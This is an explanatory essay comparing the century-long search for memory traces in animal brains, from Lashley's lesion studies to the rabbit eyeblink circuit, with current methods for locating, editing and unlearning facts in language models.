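# Lessons from the search for memory traces in brains for locating and removing knowledge in language models

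## What a memory trace is in a brain and in a language model

A memory trace, or engram, is the lasting physical change that stores a particular memory. Neuroscientists have searched animal brains for such traces for more than a century, at first by cutting out tissue and later by switching single cells on and off with light. Machine learning researchers have more recently begun a similar search inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict what comes next. Some want to correct facts that a model gets wrong, and others want to delete knowledge from it. How far the older search can guide the newer one depends on what counts as a trace in each system, and the two kinds of trace are only partly alike.

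### The trace in a brain

Nerve cells in the brain, called neurons, pass signals to one another across small junctions called synapses. A neuron fires when the combined signals reaching it pass a threshold. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which lets the brain retain information after an experience ends. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles perception, movement and much of thought. The hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the cortex at the side of the head, is essential for forming memories of events. The amygdala, a small cluster of neurons next to the hippocampus, plays a large part in fear.

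The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904, long before anyone could observe one. *The Mneme* (1921), the English edition of his book, defines it as "the enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance" that a stimulus leaves behind. (Irritable substance is living tissue that responds to stimulation, above all nerve tissue.) The key word is "latent", because a trace does nothing observable until something reactivates it, a process Semon called "ecphory". He noticed that a tiny part of the original situation is often enough to bring back the whole. His theory was broader than the modern use of the word, since he thought offspring could inherit engrams, but he refused to guess at the mechanism, which is probably one reason the definition has lasted.

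Modern researchers tie memory traces, or engrams, to cells. In *Memory engrams*, Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) define engram cells as those that a learning experience activates and physically or chemically changes, and that become active again when part of the original situation returns, so that the animal remembers. One cell can belong to several engrams. They also describe an "engram complex", made up of connected groups of cells in different brain regions that each support part of the memory.

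Much of the evidence comes from one procedure, contextual fear conditioning. An experimenter puts a mouse in an unfamiliar box, lets it explore, and shocks its feet. Later, often the next day, the experimenter puts the mouse back in the box without shocking it. A mouse that remembers will freeze, holding still except for its breathing, and the experimenter measures memory by the share of time it spends freezing. The experimenter also needs to test the mouse in a different box, because a mouse that is simply frightened would freeze anywhere. In a common variant, a tone comes before the shock, and the mouse later freezes when it hears the tone. Even this small memory seems to have parts in several places. On the usual account, cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex represent the box, while cells in the amygdala supply the fear.

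Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, acknowledge that nobody has yet found a complete engram. Their criteria differ somewhat from Josselyn and Tonegawa's. They require that the cells be active during learning, that the memory fail without them, and that reactivating them be enough to trigger recall. The last two criteria describe what happens when an experimenter interferes, whereas Josselyn and Tonegawa's definition describes what happens to a cell during ordinary learning and recall, so a cell could meet one set of criteria and fail the other. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, doubt that the engram is one stable physical thing. They would define it as a pattern of causes that different physical parts can realise. If they are right, there may be more than one correct answer to where a given memory is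 located.

### The trace in a language model

If a language model receives the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", it should give "Paris" a high probability. The question is what inside the model makes that happen.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the model adds two things to the vector at each token:

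h(new) = h(old) + a + m

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Attention can add to the vector at "Tower" the information that the previous word was "Eiffel", and a feed-forward block can then add information associated with that name. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token, "in", to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

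The weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies these vectors. Training sets them, and ordinary use does not change them. The vectors and everything else the model computes on the way to an answer are activations, which normally disappear afterwards. Of the two, the weights fit Semon's definition, because they endure and have no effect until a prompt arrives. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from the information in the prompt. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, the model may well answer "Rome" for the rest of that conversation, although no weight has changed. In a new conversation it will answer "Paris" again.

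So which weights? The most influential answer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward blocks contain about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. Geva and colleagues treat each row of the first matrix as a key, k, and the matching row of the second as a value, v. The block compares the incoming vector x with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds to the output:

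m = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

For the example sentence, some keys would match the vector at "Tower", and their values would push the result towards "Paris".

To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer and sampled 160 keys. For each key, a graduate student read the 25 training passages that matched it best. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes" or passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token agreed with the actual next token of its key's best-matching passage at most about 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times better than chance but still rare. Each layer also combined many entries instead of looking up a single one for each fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50%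 of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top-ranked token after the values were summed was not the top-ranked token of any single value.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole second matrix of a feed-forward block as the memory, with no special role for single rows. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object ("Eiffel Tower", "is in", "Paris"). They hypothesize that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token ("Tower"), and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

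Researchers who edit models still build on this picture. *MuEdit* (2026) assumes that factual knowledge sits mainly in the feed-forward blocks, and Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, found that disabling those blocks weakened the recall of facts about 100 entities far more than disabling attention did. This is a good working assumption, but it has two weak points. One is that attention may store facts too, as the analysis in *ACE* (2025) suggests. The other is that a key that responds to a recognisable pattern is not yet evidence that the model has learned anything there. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the search for readable keys with newer models and automatic scoring, and the keys held up well. But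 in a test of how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from the keys that respond, the keys of Gemma 2 scored 0.83 and those of an untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.80.

The biological criteria carry over awkwardly. In an ordinary model every training step adjusts nearly all the weights a little, so "active at learning" and "lastingly changed" exclude almost nothing. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, get around this by asking for a part of the weights that reproduces the model's internal response to a target concept and does nothing for other inputs. Adding that part to a blank network should create the memory, and subtracting it from the trained one should remove the memory. For a layer with weight matrix W their solution is

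W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ summarise the layer's inputs for the target and for everything else, and † marks a generalised inverse. In an image classifier, subtracting the part for one class lowered accuracy on that class and left the others roughly intact. The trace in this sense has no address. It is a component of the weights in every layer at once, overlapping with all the others. The formula also uses the final weights and treats the untrained network as blank, so it isolates what now serves the concept, which need not be what the training examples of that concept put there.

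### Storage, retrieval and the place to intervene

Three questions about how a language model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can have different answers: which weights store the link, what else has to work for the model to output "Paris", and which weights someone could change to make it output "Rome". A good deal of confusion in both neuroscience and language model research comes from expecting one answer to all three.

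The brain can store a memory that it fails to retrieve. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* (Miry, Li and Chen, 2021) reviews two theories of what the hippocampus stores. According to the first, it holds only an index, and its cells have no content of their own but reactivate the cells in the cortex that do. According to the second, the hippocampus contributes content, a map of the place where the event happened. Miry and colleagues think that the two theories can be reconciled. Suppose that an experimenter silences some hippocampal cells and the mouse no longer freezes. Both theories predict this result, but on the index theory the content is still in the cortex. Josselyn and Tonegawa also describe "silent" engrams in amnesic mice, which are memories that remain stored but that the ordinary cue no longer retrieves. The box no longer makes the mouse freeze, but it does freeze when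 an experimenter artificially reactivates the right cells.

Language models have a similar division. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish looking up a fact from extracting it into the answer. In their main example, feed-forward blocks add an athlete's sport to the vector at the athlete's name, and other components later move the sport into the output. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then retrained only those layers so that the model would give a different sport. Compared with retraining the components that most affect the output, this made the original answer harder to recover, both through multiple-choice questions and through further training on some of the edited facts. The output-based methods probably altered mostly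 extraction. A model edited that way might fail to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the vector at "Tower" still encoded Paris, which another question could bring out.

The best place to edit a fact need not be the place that stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which means corrupting the model's input and then restoring single internal states to see which bring the right answer back. They then overwrote the fact at various layers. The correlation between the tracing results and editing success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in the layer that editors usually choose. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Average edit scores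 were above 96% in every layer they tried except the last.

This result has two possible explanations. An edit may be able to override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Or causal tracing may never have measured storage, since it restores activations and the fact is in the weights. The data do not settle which explanation is right. Salehjahromi and colleagues warn more generally that a strong causal effect may only reveal an important step in a process that runs through many parts, which is consistent with both explanations. The result does show that a successful edit is not proof that the editor found the storage site.

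The choice of layer still matters when editing a model. *LSTMem* (2026) wrote thousands of facts into the early, middle or late layers of a small model. Writing to later layers gave better recall of the new facts but did much more damage to existing knowledge, and the middle layers gave the best balance. These results help in choosing which layers to edit, but they are only weak evidence of where the old facts were stored.

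### Why remove knowledge, and how to look for it

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it states a different fact while the rest of its knowledge stays the same. Unlearning removes specified knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Han and colleagues give the usual reasons for unlearning. Models retain sensitive personal data, copyrighted text and harmful material from their training data. For example, a person may want to remove their home address, a publisher a novel, and a developer instructions for making a weapon.

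The purpose determines which of the three questions matters most. An outdated fact can be corrected at any place in the model where the change works and does little harm. That is not enough for removing weapon instructions, because an attacker will try every other route to whatever is left. Han and colleagues treat unlearning as a kind of editing in which the new answer is "unknown", but a model can learn to give that answer and still hold the knowledge. The target is also usually larger than one sentence. Removing the Eiffel Tower as an entity would mean removing its height, its builder and its place in films, however a question is phrased. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes facts as entangled in weights that other knowledge also uses, so a deletion can damage knowledge that was meant to be kept.

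A searcher therefore first decides which tests will show that the knowledge is present, then looks for candidate sites by recording activity while the system learns and recalls. Next, the searcher activates a candidate site, or writes into it, to see whether that alone produces the remembered behaviour, and switches it off to see whether the behaviour fails. Even if it fails, copies may remain elsewhere, or the knowledge may be intact but inaccessible. It helps to try the methods on a system where the searcher already knows the storage site or has chosen it. The psychologist Karl Lashley, who cut pieces out of the cortex of rats for some thirty years and never found the trace, had few of these checks available.

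## Lashley's lesion experiments and the errors in reading them

Lashley took his method and his question from nineteenth-century physiologists, who removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. Tizard's *Theories of brain localization from Flourens to Lashley* begins with Pierre Flourens, who in the 1820s cut away a pigeon's cerebral hemispheres layer by layer. The bird's sight weakened with each cut, and by the time it was blind it was also deaf. Flourens concluded that the hemispheres work as one organ, and that an animal can recover as long as enough of that organ remains. His surgery was crude, and Tizard is certain that it damaged more than the hemispheres and that infection and swelling spread the damage further.

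By the 1870s most physiologists had moved to the opposite view and were dividing the cortex into centres. Many of their early maps were wrong. David Ferrier placed vision in the angular gyrus, in front of the real visual area at the back of the brain, probably because he had unknowingly cut the fibres that carry visual signals to that area. Friedrich Goltz rejected such centres altogether in 1882. In 1890 Hermann Munk accepted that larger lesions (permanent damage to brain tissue) did more harm to intelligence wherever they fell, but he thought that each part of the cortex held its own mental images, so a larger lesion destroyed more of them. The same reasoning could also explain Lashley's results forty years later.

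Shepherd Ivory Franz made the lesion method usable for studying memory by training animals before he operated. In experiments published in 1907, he taught cats and monkeys to escape from a puzzle box, then removed both frontal lobes. The animals lost the trick but relearned it in about as many trials as they had first needed. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that Franz taught Lashley to operate, and that the two published their first joint results in 1917. Lashley added to the method by using more animals, which allowed statistics, and by measuring each lesion after the animal died.

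### A habit in one third of the cortex

Lashley's clearest results came from a simple habit. A rat had to choose between two alleys, one lit by a small lamp and one dark. It found food at the end of the lit alley and got a shock in the dark one. *The relation of learning and retention to the extent of cerebral lesions* reported the first figures in 1925, comparing rats operated on before training with rats operated on afterwards. In both groups, Lashley destroyed parts of the occipital third of the cortex, the region at the back that contains the visual area.

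The 14 rats with lesions made before training learned normally. They averaged 45.6 errors before mastering the task, against 41.5 for 60 intact rats, and the number of errors had almost no relation to lesion size. The other 23 rats learned the task first, had the operation, and went back to the box seven days later. Their errors in relearning ranged from none in some rats to 83 in one, and correlated strongly with lesion size (rank correlation 0.864). Lashley (1926), in *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, found the same pattern in a larger series.

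| Series | Rats | Cortex destroyed | Correlation of lesion size with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925, lesion before training | 14 | 13–40% | 0.084 |
| 1925, lesion after training | 23 | 1.5–31.6% | 0.864 |
| 1926, lesion before training | 48 | 3.5–43.9% | 0.088 |
| 1926, lesion after training | 49 | 1.5–31.9% | 0.721 |

Lashley measured how much of a habit survived by counting the errors rats made in relearning it. A rat that has kept some of the habit relearns it with less practice than it first needed, and psychologists call this reduction "savings". The 49 rats in the 1926 study averaged about 42 errors in their original training. After a week's rest, before the operation, they averaged 1.4. After the operation they averaged 13.7, so they had lost roughly a third of the benefit of their training.

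Lashley tested the obvious alternative explanations. If the shock of surgery were responsible, equally large lesions elsewhere should have had the same effect, but damage to the frontal and parietal areas left the habit more or less intact. Ten more rats rested for fourteen days instead of seven and did no better. To check whether the rats were following heat rather than light, he switched the lamps just after some of them had chosen, so that the hot bulb was now dark. The rats followed the light. He also worried that knowing roughly how large each lesion was during testing might bias him, but in five rats he had badly misjudged the size, and their performance fitted the size he measured after death.

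Lashley gave most attention to blindness. A large lesion might leave a rat with large blind patches, and a rat that often fails to see the lamp will make mistakes. Lashley answered that blind patches hide new objects as well as familiar ones, so rats with lesions made before training should have learned slowly, but they did not. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the operation changed how the lamp looked. A rat trained before surgery might then need retraining even though its memory was undamaged, whereas a rat trained after surgery would have known only the new appearance.

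Lashley's larger lesions also generally cut deeper and injured more of the hippocampus beneath the cortex. He could measure this damage, but he had too few rats to separate its effect statistically from that of the cortical damage. He judged from the anatomy that the hippocampus was probably not involved.

He then looked for a focal point, a small spot on which the whole habit depended. The lesions of the seven worst-performing rats shared only a small region at the top of the occipital area, but seven other rats had lost all of that region and made no more than two errors each. Twenty-one rats made five errors or fewer, and their lesions together covered the entire occipital third except for one extreme edge. So no single point was indispensable, but the results would have been the same if several points had each supported part of the habit.

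Lashley concluded that the habit did have a location, because damage outside the occipital third usually spared it and extensive damage inside abolished it. He wrote that "the mnemonic trace or engram has a definite localization", but he could not find any finer localization within that third. He also found it odd that rats without the area learned the task at normal speed, while rats that had learned with the area intact came to depend on it. Whether a brain can form a habit without a certain region is therefore a separate question from whether a trained animal's habit depends on that region.

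### Mazes and the two laws

Lashley's 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, extended the work to mazes. The hardest, Maze III, had eight blind alleys. Thomas (1970), in *Mass function and equipotentiality*, quotes the procedure for testing retention. A rat ran the maze once on the first day and five times a day after that, until it had made ten consecutive runs without an error. After ten days' rest, Lashley retrained it to the same standard to measure how much it forgot without surgery. He operated immediately afterwards, waited another ten days, and retrained the rat until it again made ten perfect runs or had completed 150 trials. He reported that no rat with less than 10% of its cortex destroyed lost the habit to any significant extent, and that serious loss was rare below 15%.

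Lashley is remembered for two principles he drew from the maze experiments. Mass action is the claim that the loss of a habit depends on how much cortex a lesion destroys. Equipotentiality is the claim that any intact part of a functional area can do what a destroyed part did.

Both claims were narrower than they sound. Equipotentiality applied within a functional area, which for the lamp habit was the occipital third of the cortex. Lashley thought the functional area for complex mazes was the whole cortex, and readers have often mistaken this special case for the general rule. For example, New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley* attributes to him the view that memory traces are spread over the entire cortex, while *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) keeps his restriction to functional areas.

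Mass action also had limits. In *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, a later paper in the same series, Lashley and Wiley compiled correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier experiments. For maze learning, the correlation was 0.86 with eight blind alleys, 0.65 with three and 0.30 with one. For retention, it was 0.51 with eight and zero with one. Pattern vision was unrelated to lesion size because it depended on a critical area in an all-or-nothing way. Lashley and Wiley also acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence that different regions were equivalent in maze learning. The 1929 comparison had used few animals, its groups of lesions overlapped, and the average difference of 13% between the groups "may have been really significant".

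Lashley had long known that scattered local storage could explain his results. In his early papers he assumed that each habit had many duplicate pathways through the area, so that a small lesion left enough of them intact. By 1926 he doubted this, partly because his lesions had cut the connections within the occipital area in nearly every direction with little effect on the habit. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) still allowed that the cells for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered". But on the same page he noted that retention of habits learned after brain injury also depended on the amount of remaining tissue, and wrote that this could be interpreted only as evidence that "memory is not a function of individual cells".

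The word "only" was the mistake. Scattered cells predict the same dependence, as the calculation further on shows.

Lashley also argued from the flexibility of behaviour. A rat that had learned to recognise a white figure on a black ground still recognised it when he reversed the brightness or replaced the figure with an outline. A rat with a damaged cerebellum might roll through a maze, but it still took the correct path. These results are strong evidence against a fixed chain of connections from particular cells in the eye to particular muscles. They are much weaker evidence against localized storage, because a small group of cells could respond to a shape after earlier stages of vision had discarded its brightness, or could represent a path without specifying the movements.

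In 1950 Lashley summed up 33 years of work in "In Search of the Engram". According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram*, he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that a trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. The paper is better known for a wry remark near the end, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*. Lashley wrote that when he reviewed the evidence, he sometimes felt forced to conclude that "learning is just not possible", although he conceded that it "sometimes does occur".

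### Cues, places and Lashley's replies

The psychologist Walter Hunter published the most important objection in 1930. According to the historian Weidman, Hunter held that Lashley's data fitted the old theory of the nervous system, in which particular connections link stimuli to responses. Tizard sets out the argument, which Ivan Pavlov also made. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If a lesion destroys the cortex for one sense, the rat uses the others. No single lesion therefore abolishes the habit, but larger lesions take away more of the cues.

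Lashley replied with experiments that removed the cues and left the cortex alone. Rats still learned mazes after he had removed their eyes or cut the pathways that carry the feel of movement. But Hunter would have predicted this if Lashley took away only one sense at a time. In a stronger test, which Lashley described in 1930, he and a colleague, Miss Ball, cut the sensory pathways in the spinal cord and also removed all external guidance once the rat had taken its bearings in the starting box. The rats still ran the maze without disruption. This test was not decisive, because later experiments suggested that sensations of movement can reach the brain by routes around such cuts.

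Other results favoured Hunter. In 1941, Finley removed about 10% of rats' cortex, all of it within the visual area, and found that these rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats did. If that tissue had contributed to some general capacity for learning mazes, removing it should have impaired learning even in the dark. Pickett trained blind rats in a maze they had to learn by the feel of their movements. Damage towards the front of the cortex made them lose part of the habit, while damage to the visual area had little effect. Tizard thought the evidence too contradictory to settle the matter, but it at least showed that Lashley's interpretation was one of several.

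Another criticism concerned the location of the damage. In 1935 the psychologist I. Krechevsky linked rats' "hypotheses", their systematic ways of guessing at a problem, to two areas of cortex, one for spatial guesses and one for visual guesses. If he was right, equal amounts of cortex were not interchangeable, because losing one area would impair one way of solving the problem but not the other.

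Thomas reanalyzed Lashley's data for Maze III by grouping the rats by lesion size and comparing their errors before and after surgery. Five rats with lesions of 9.7 to 11.0% of the cortex made significantly more errors after surgery, as did thirteen with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9%, although 15% had become the accepted minimum for an effect. A 1953 replication had endorsed that minimum even though its smallest lesion was 17.9%. A lower threshold is compatible with mass action, but all five rats in the first group had damage in the parietal and occipital region. When Thomas divided the thirteen by lesion location, the five with damage in that region were impaired, as were four whose parietal damage extended into frontal or temporal cortex. The other four had little or no damage in the parietal and occipital region and showed no significant loss.

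Lashley had seen part of this pattern. Some of his rats had lost as much as 31% of the cortex and still ran the maze well, and a composite drawing of their lesions shows that most of the parietal area had survived. He dismissed this because the area had also survived in many rats that lost the habit. Thomas replied that large lesions elsewhere may well abolish a habit without making the parietal area any less important. Thomas's reanalysis is also open to criticism, because he chose the groups after seeing the data and a null result in four rats is weak evidence. He also agreed with Lashley in part. Five rats had lesions of 4.5 to 4.9% inside the suspect region and no deficit at all, "so something of a mass effect must be operating".

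The next experiment avoided the problem of choosing groups afterwards. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, trained 22 rats on Maze III and aimed small lesions at three places. Rats with lesions in the parietal cortex or on the inner surface of the frontal lobes made more errors afterwards. Rats with frontal pole lesions or sham operations did not. The deficits were small compared with those from Lashley's largest lesions, so both the amount and the place of the damage matter. Lashley was unlikely to find the inner frontal site because he left the inner surfaces of the hemispheres out of his measurements. Cortical lesions also could not reveal a trace outside the cortex, such as the one in the cerebellum that a conditioned eyeblink depends on.

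### Ten local traces that satisfy both laws

A small calculation shows how purely local storage can produce both of Lashley's laws. Suppose a rat's knowledge of a maze consists of ten traces, each tied to one cue, such as a smell at the second turn or a rough patch of floor at the fifth. Each trace occupies a single tiny spot in the cortex. The spots are located at random and differ from rat to rat, and a rat makes extra errors in proportion to the number of traces it loses.

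A lesion that destroys a fraction f of the cortex then has a probability f of hitting any given trace, so

average number of traces lost = 10f

A 20% lesion removes two traces on average and a 40% lesion removes four, which is mass action. The formula doesn't include the lesion's position, so a 20% lesion at the front does as much harm on average as one at the back. This looks like equipotentiality, even though no surviving trace has taken over the work of a lost one.

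The alternative is uniform storage, in which every patch of cortex carries an equal share of the whole habit. It gives the same averages, and a graph of average errors against lesion size cannot tell the two apart. The difference lies in the variation between rats. With uniform storage, every 20% lesion costs a rat 20% of the habit. With ten local traces, the number lost has a standard deviation of

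√(10 f (1 − f))

which is about 1.3 when f is 0.2. Around 11% of the rats would lose no trace at all and 12% would lose four or more.

A strong correlation between lesion size and errors does not rule out local traces either. If lesions range evenly from 5 to 35% of the cortex, ten scattered traces give a correlation of about 0.57 between lesion size and traces lost. Lashley's figure for retention of the eight-alley maze was 0.51. His higher figures for the lamp habit, 0.72 and 0.86, are also compatible with local traces. If that habit consisted of ten traces all within the occipital third of the cortex, perhaps for lamps in different parts of the visual field, a lesion there would hit three times as large a share of them. For Lashley's 1926 lesion sizes, the expected correlation would then rise to about 0.83. His correlations are therefore about as large as local storage would produce, although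 this does not show that rats have ten traces.

The steady decline in this example depends on the traces being different from one another. If they were ten complete copies, each enough to run the maze, a 20% lesion would almost never have an effect, because it would have to hit all ten. W. W. Norton's chapter offers both many different local connections and several copies of the same memory as explanations of Lashley's findings. Only the first produces a steady decline by itself, although later research has found that a memory can have more than one storage site.

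Several measurements could distinguish local traces from uniform storage. The simplest is the spread of errors among rats with lesions of nearly equal size, and Lashley's 1926 table allows a rough check. Seven rats had lesions of 14.5 to 16.3% of the cortex, and they made 0, 4, 5, 10, 16, 20 and 39 errors in relearning the task. Uniform storage would not easily explain that much variation. But the same rats had made 16 to 73 errors when they first learned the task, so much of the spread could be ordinary differences between animals. A proper test would make the same lesion in many rats to measure how much their errors vary when the damage is identical.

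Recording where in the maze each error occurs would be more informative. A rat that has lost the traces for the second and fifth turns should fail at those turns and do well at the rest, whereas if storage is uniform, it should do slightly worse at every turn. Lashley's analyses used total errors, which cannot show this difference. An experimenter could also combine a lesion with the removal of a cue, as Finley did by testing in the dark. If the lesion has destroyed only visual traces, darkness should not impair the rat further. If storage is uniform, the lesion should do harm whether the light is on or off.

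### The same inference in a language model

A researcher can easily repeat the mistake by ablating a language model one component at a time, which means removing or silencing each component to see what the model can no longer do. Suppose that ten rows in the model's feed-forward blocks each add one point to the score for "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and that the best rival token scores 6.5. This is a simplification, but Geva and colleagues did find that each layer combines many entries. Ablating any one row leaves "Paris" with nine points, so the model still gives the right answer, as it does after losing any two or three rows. A researcher who tried all 175 of these combinations and noted only the model's answer would see no effect, and might report that the fact has no location. Yet the ten rows hold all of it, and removing any four changes the answer.

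Recording the score for "Paris" as well as the answer would have revealed each of the ten rows at the first attempt. Lashley likewise learned more by counting a rat's errors than by asking whether it still had the habit. Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in almost every layer, but this shows only where a new fact can be put, so it is not evidence of equipotentiality. When ablating a single component has no visible effect, this shows that the model can answer without that component while all the others are still working.

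## Choosing the tests that show whether something is remembered

A rat can run a maze by sight, smell or touch, so its memory of the maze might have many parts, but Lashley measured it only by counting errors. The American psychologist Richard F. Thompson decided in about 1970 to continue Lashley's search, and he began by looking for a better behaviour to study. Thompson, Donegan and colleagues later described the choice of behaviour as "of critical importance". His laboratory considered many tasks before settling on a very simple one, in which a rabbit learns to blink at a tone.

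### A blink with a known time and route

*The Role of the Cerebellum in Classical Conditioning of Discrete Behavioral Responses* (Thompson and Steinmetz, 2009) describes the standard procedure. A rabbit hears a 350-millisecond tone, and a puff of air hits its eye during the last 100 milliseconds. At first it blinks only at the puff. After enough pairings it also blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives.

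A reflex blink begins 25 to 40 milliseconds after the puff, whereas a learned blink begins no sooner than 90 to 100 milliseconds after the tone. The learned blink also peaks at about the moment the puff is due, over a wide range of intervals between tone and puff, so the rabbit has learned when to blink as well as the movement itself. Both blinks use largely the same muscles, so a rabbit that has lost only the memory should still blink at the puff. This gives the experimenter a control that a maze lacks, and the untrained eye provides a second control.

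In 1980 and 1981 Thompson's group found cells in the interpositus nucleus, a small cluster deep in the rabbit cerebellum, whose firing rose before each learned blink and matched its shape. Lesions that included this region, on the same side as the trained eye, abolished the learned blink. The rabbits still blinked by reflex and could still learn with the other eye. Later work narrowed the critical spot to less than a cubic millimetre. Animals with lesions there never relearned the blink, even with daily training for up to 12 months, whereas Lashley's rats had relearned the lamp habit with less practice than they first needed.

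The group also traced the circuit. Signals from the tone reach the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei, and signals from the puff reach it through the inferior olive, both in the brainstem. The command for the learned blink leaves the cerebellum through the interpositus nucleus and passes through the red nucleus to the cells that drive the eye muscles.

Lashley searched only the cortex, so his method would have found nothing here. According to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*, animals that have lost the whole forebrain, including the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, can still learn to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air. Eichenbaum (2016), in *Still searching for the engram*, thinks Lashley's restriction to the cortex explains much of his failure. But the brain regions involved also depend on details of the test. If experimenters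 leave a silent gap between the tone and the puff, learning involves the hippocampus as well as the cerebellum.

### Did the lesion remove the memory or the performance?

A lesion that abolishes the learned blink may have destroyed the memory or cut the route from the memory to the eyelid. The reflex blink runs through the brainstem without needing the cerebellum, so an intact reflex shows that the eyelid still works but not that the learned blink's route does. Thompson's group also found that electrically stimulating the critical region makes even an untrained rabbit blink, so the outgoing route exists before any learning.

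Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, accept that permanent lesions and recordings cannot show where a memory is stored. They propose temporarily silencing a region while the animal is being trained, then testing the animal after the silencing wears off. If the animal performs perfectly from the first trial, it stored the memory somewhere else. If it learns no faster than an untrained animal, the silenced region either stores the memory or carries signals that the storage site needs.

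Eichenbaum reviews experiments that silenced parts of the rabbit brain during blink training. When experimenters silenced the cells that drive the eye muscles, the rabbits did not blink during training but produced full learned blinks as soon as the silencing ended. The same happened when they silenced the red nucleus or the fibres leaving the interpositus nucleus. Silencing the interpositus nucleus itself, together with the cerebellar cortex above it, prevented learning, and the rabbits later learned no faster than untrained ones. If the nucleus only relayed signals to a store further on, silencing its outgoing fibres would also have prevented learning. The nucleus and the cortex above it are therefore the most likely sites of the memory.

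Not everyone accepts this. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* cites experiments by Welsh and Harvey in which lesions of the nucleus disturbed the timing and size of both learned and reflex blinks but did not eliminate the learned ones. López-Ramos, Houdek and colleagues (2018), in *Timing correlations between cerebellar interpositus neuronal firing and classically conditioned eyelid responses*, still consider it possible either that the cerebellum acquires and stores the habit or that it mainly helps the animal perform a habit learned in other brain areas. Thompson and Steinmetz reply that some of the opposing recordings came from the back of the nucleus, whereas the critical spot is at the front. The argument was bad-tempered, and Thompson and Krupa accused several opponents of "an unshakable a priori belief".

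The silencing experiments are hard to explain if the nucleus only helped rabbits perform the blink. In that case, rabbits trained while the nucleus was silent should have blinked at the tone once it recovered, but they did not.

Even so, counting blinks can miss part of this memory. When experimenters play the tone repeatedly without the puff, the rabbit gradually stops blinking and the interpositus cells stop responding. Eichenbaum reports that cells in the cerebellar cortex keep their learned pattern long afterwards.

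### H.M. and separate memory systems

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man known as H.M. The operation relieved his epilepsy but left him almost unable to form lasting memories of facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Asking him whether he remembered the task would therefore have missed the normal learning that counting his errors revealed.

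Eichenbaum divides memory into three main systems. One links stimuli to actions and depends on the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Another links stimuli to good or bad consequences and depends on the amygdala. The third, declarative memory, covers facts and events and depends on the hippocampus. H.M. had lost much of his declarative memory but could still learn a skill.

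His case alone doesn't prove that the systems are separate. There may be only one system, and tracing a star may need less of it than remembering an event does. Researchers address this objection by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to site A impairs test 1 but spares test 2, and damage to site B does the reverse. If test 2 were merely easier, nobody should fail it and pass test 1.

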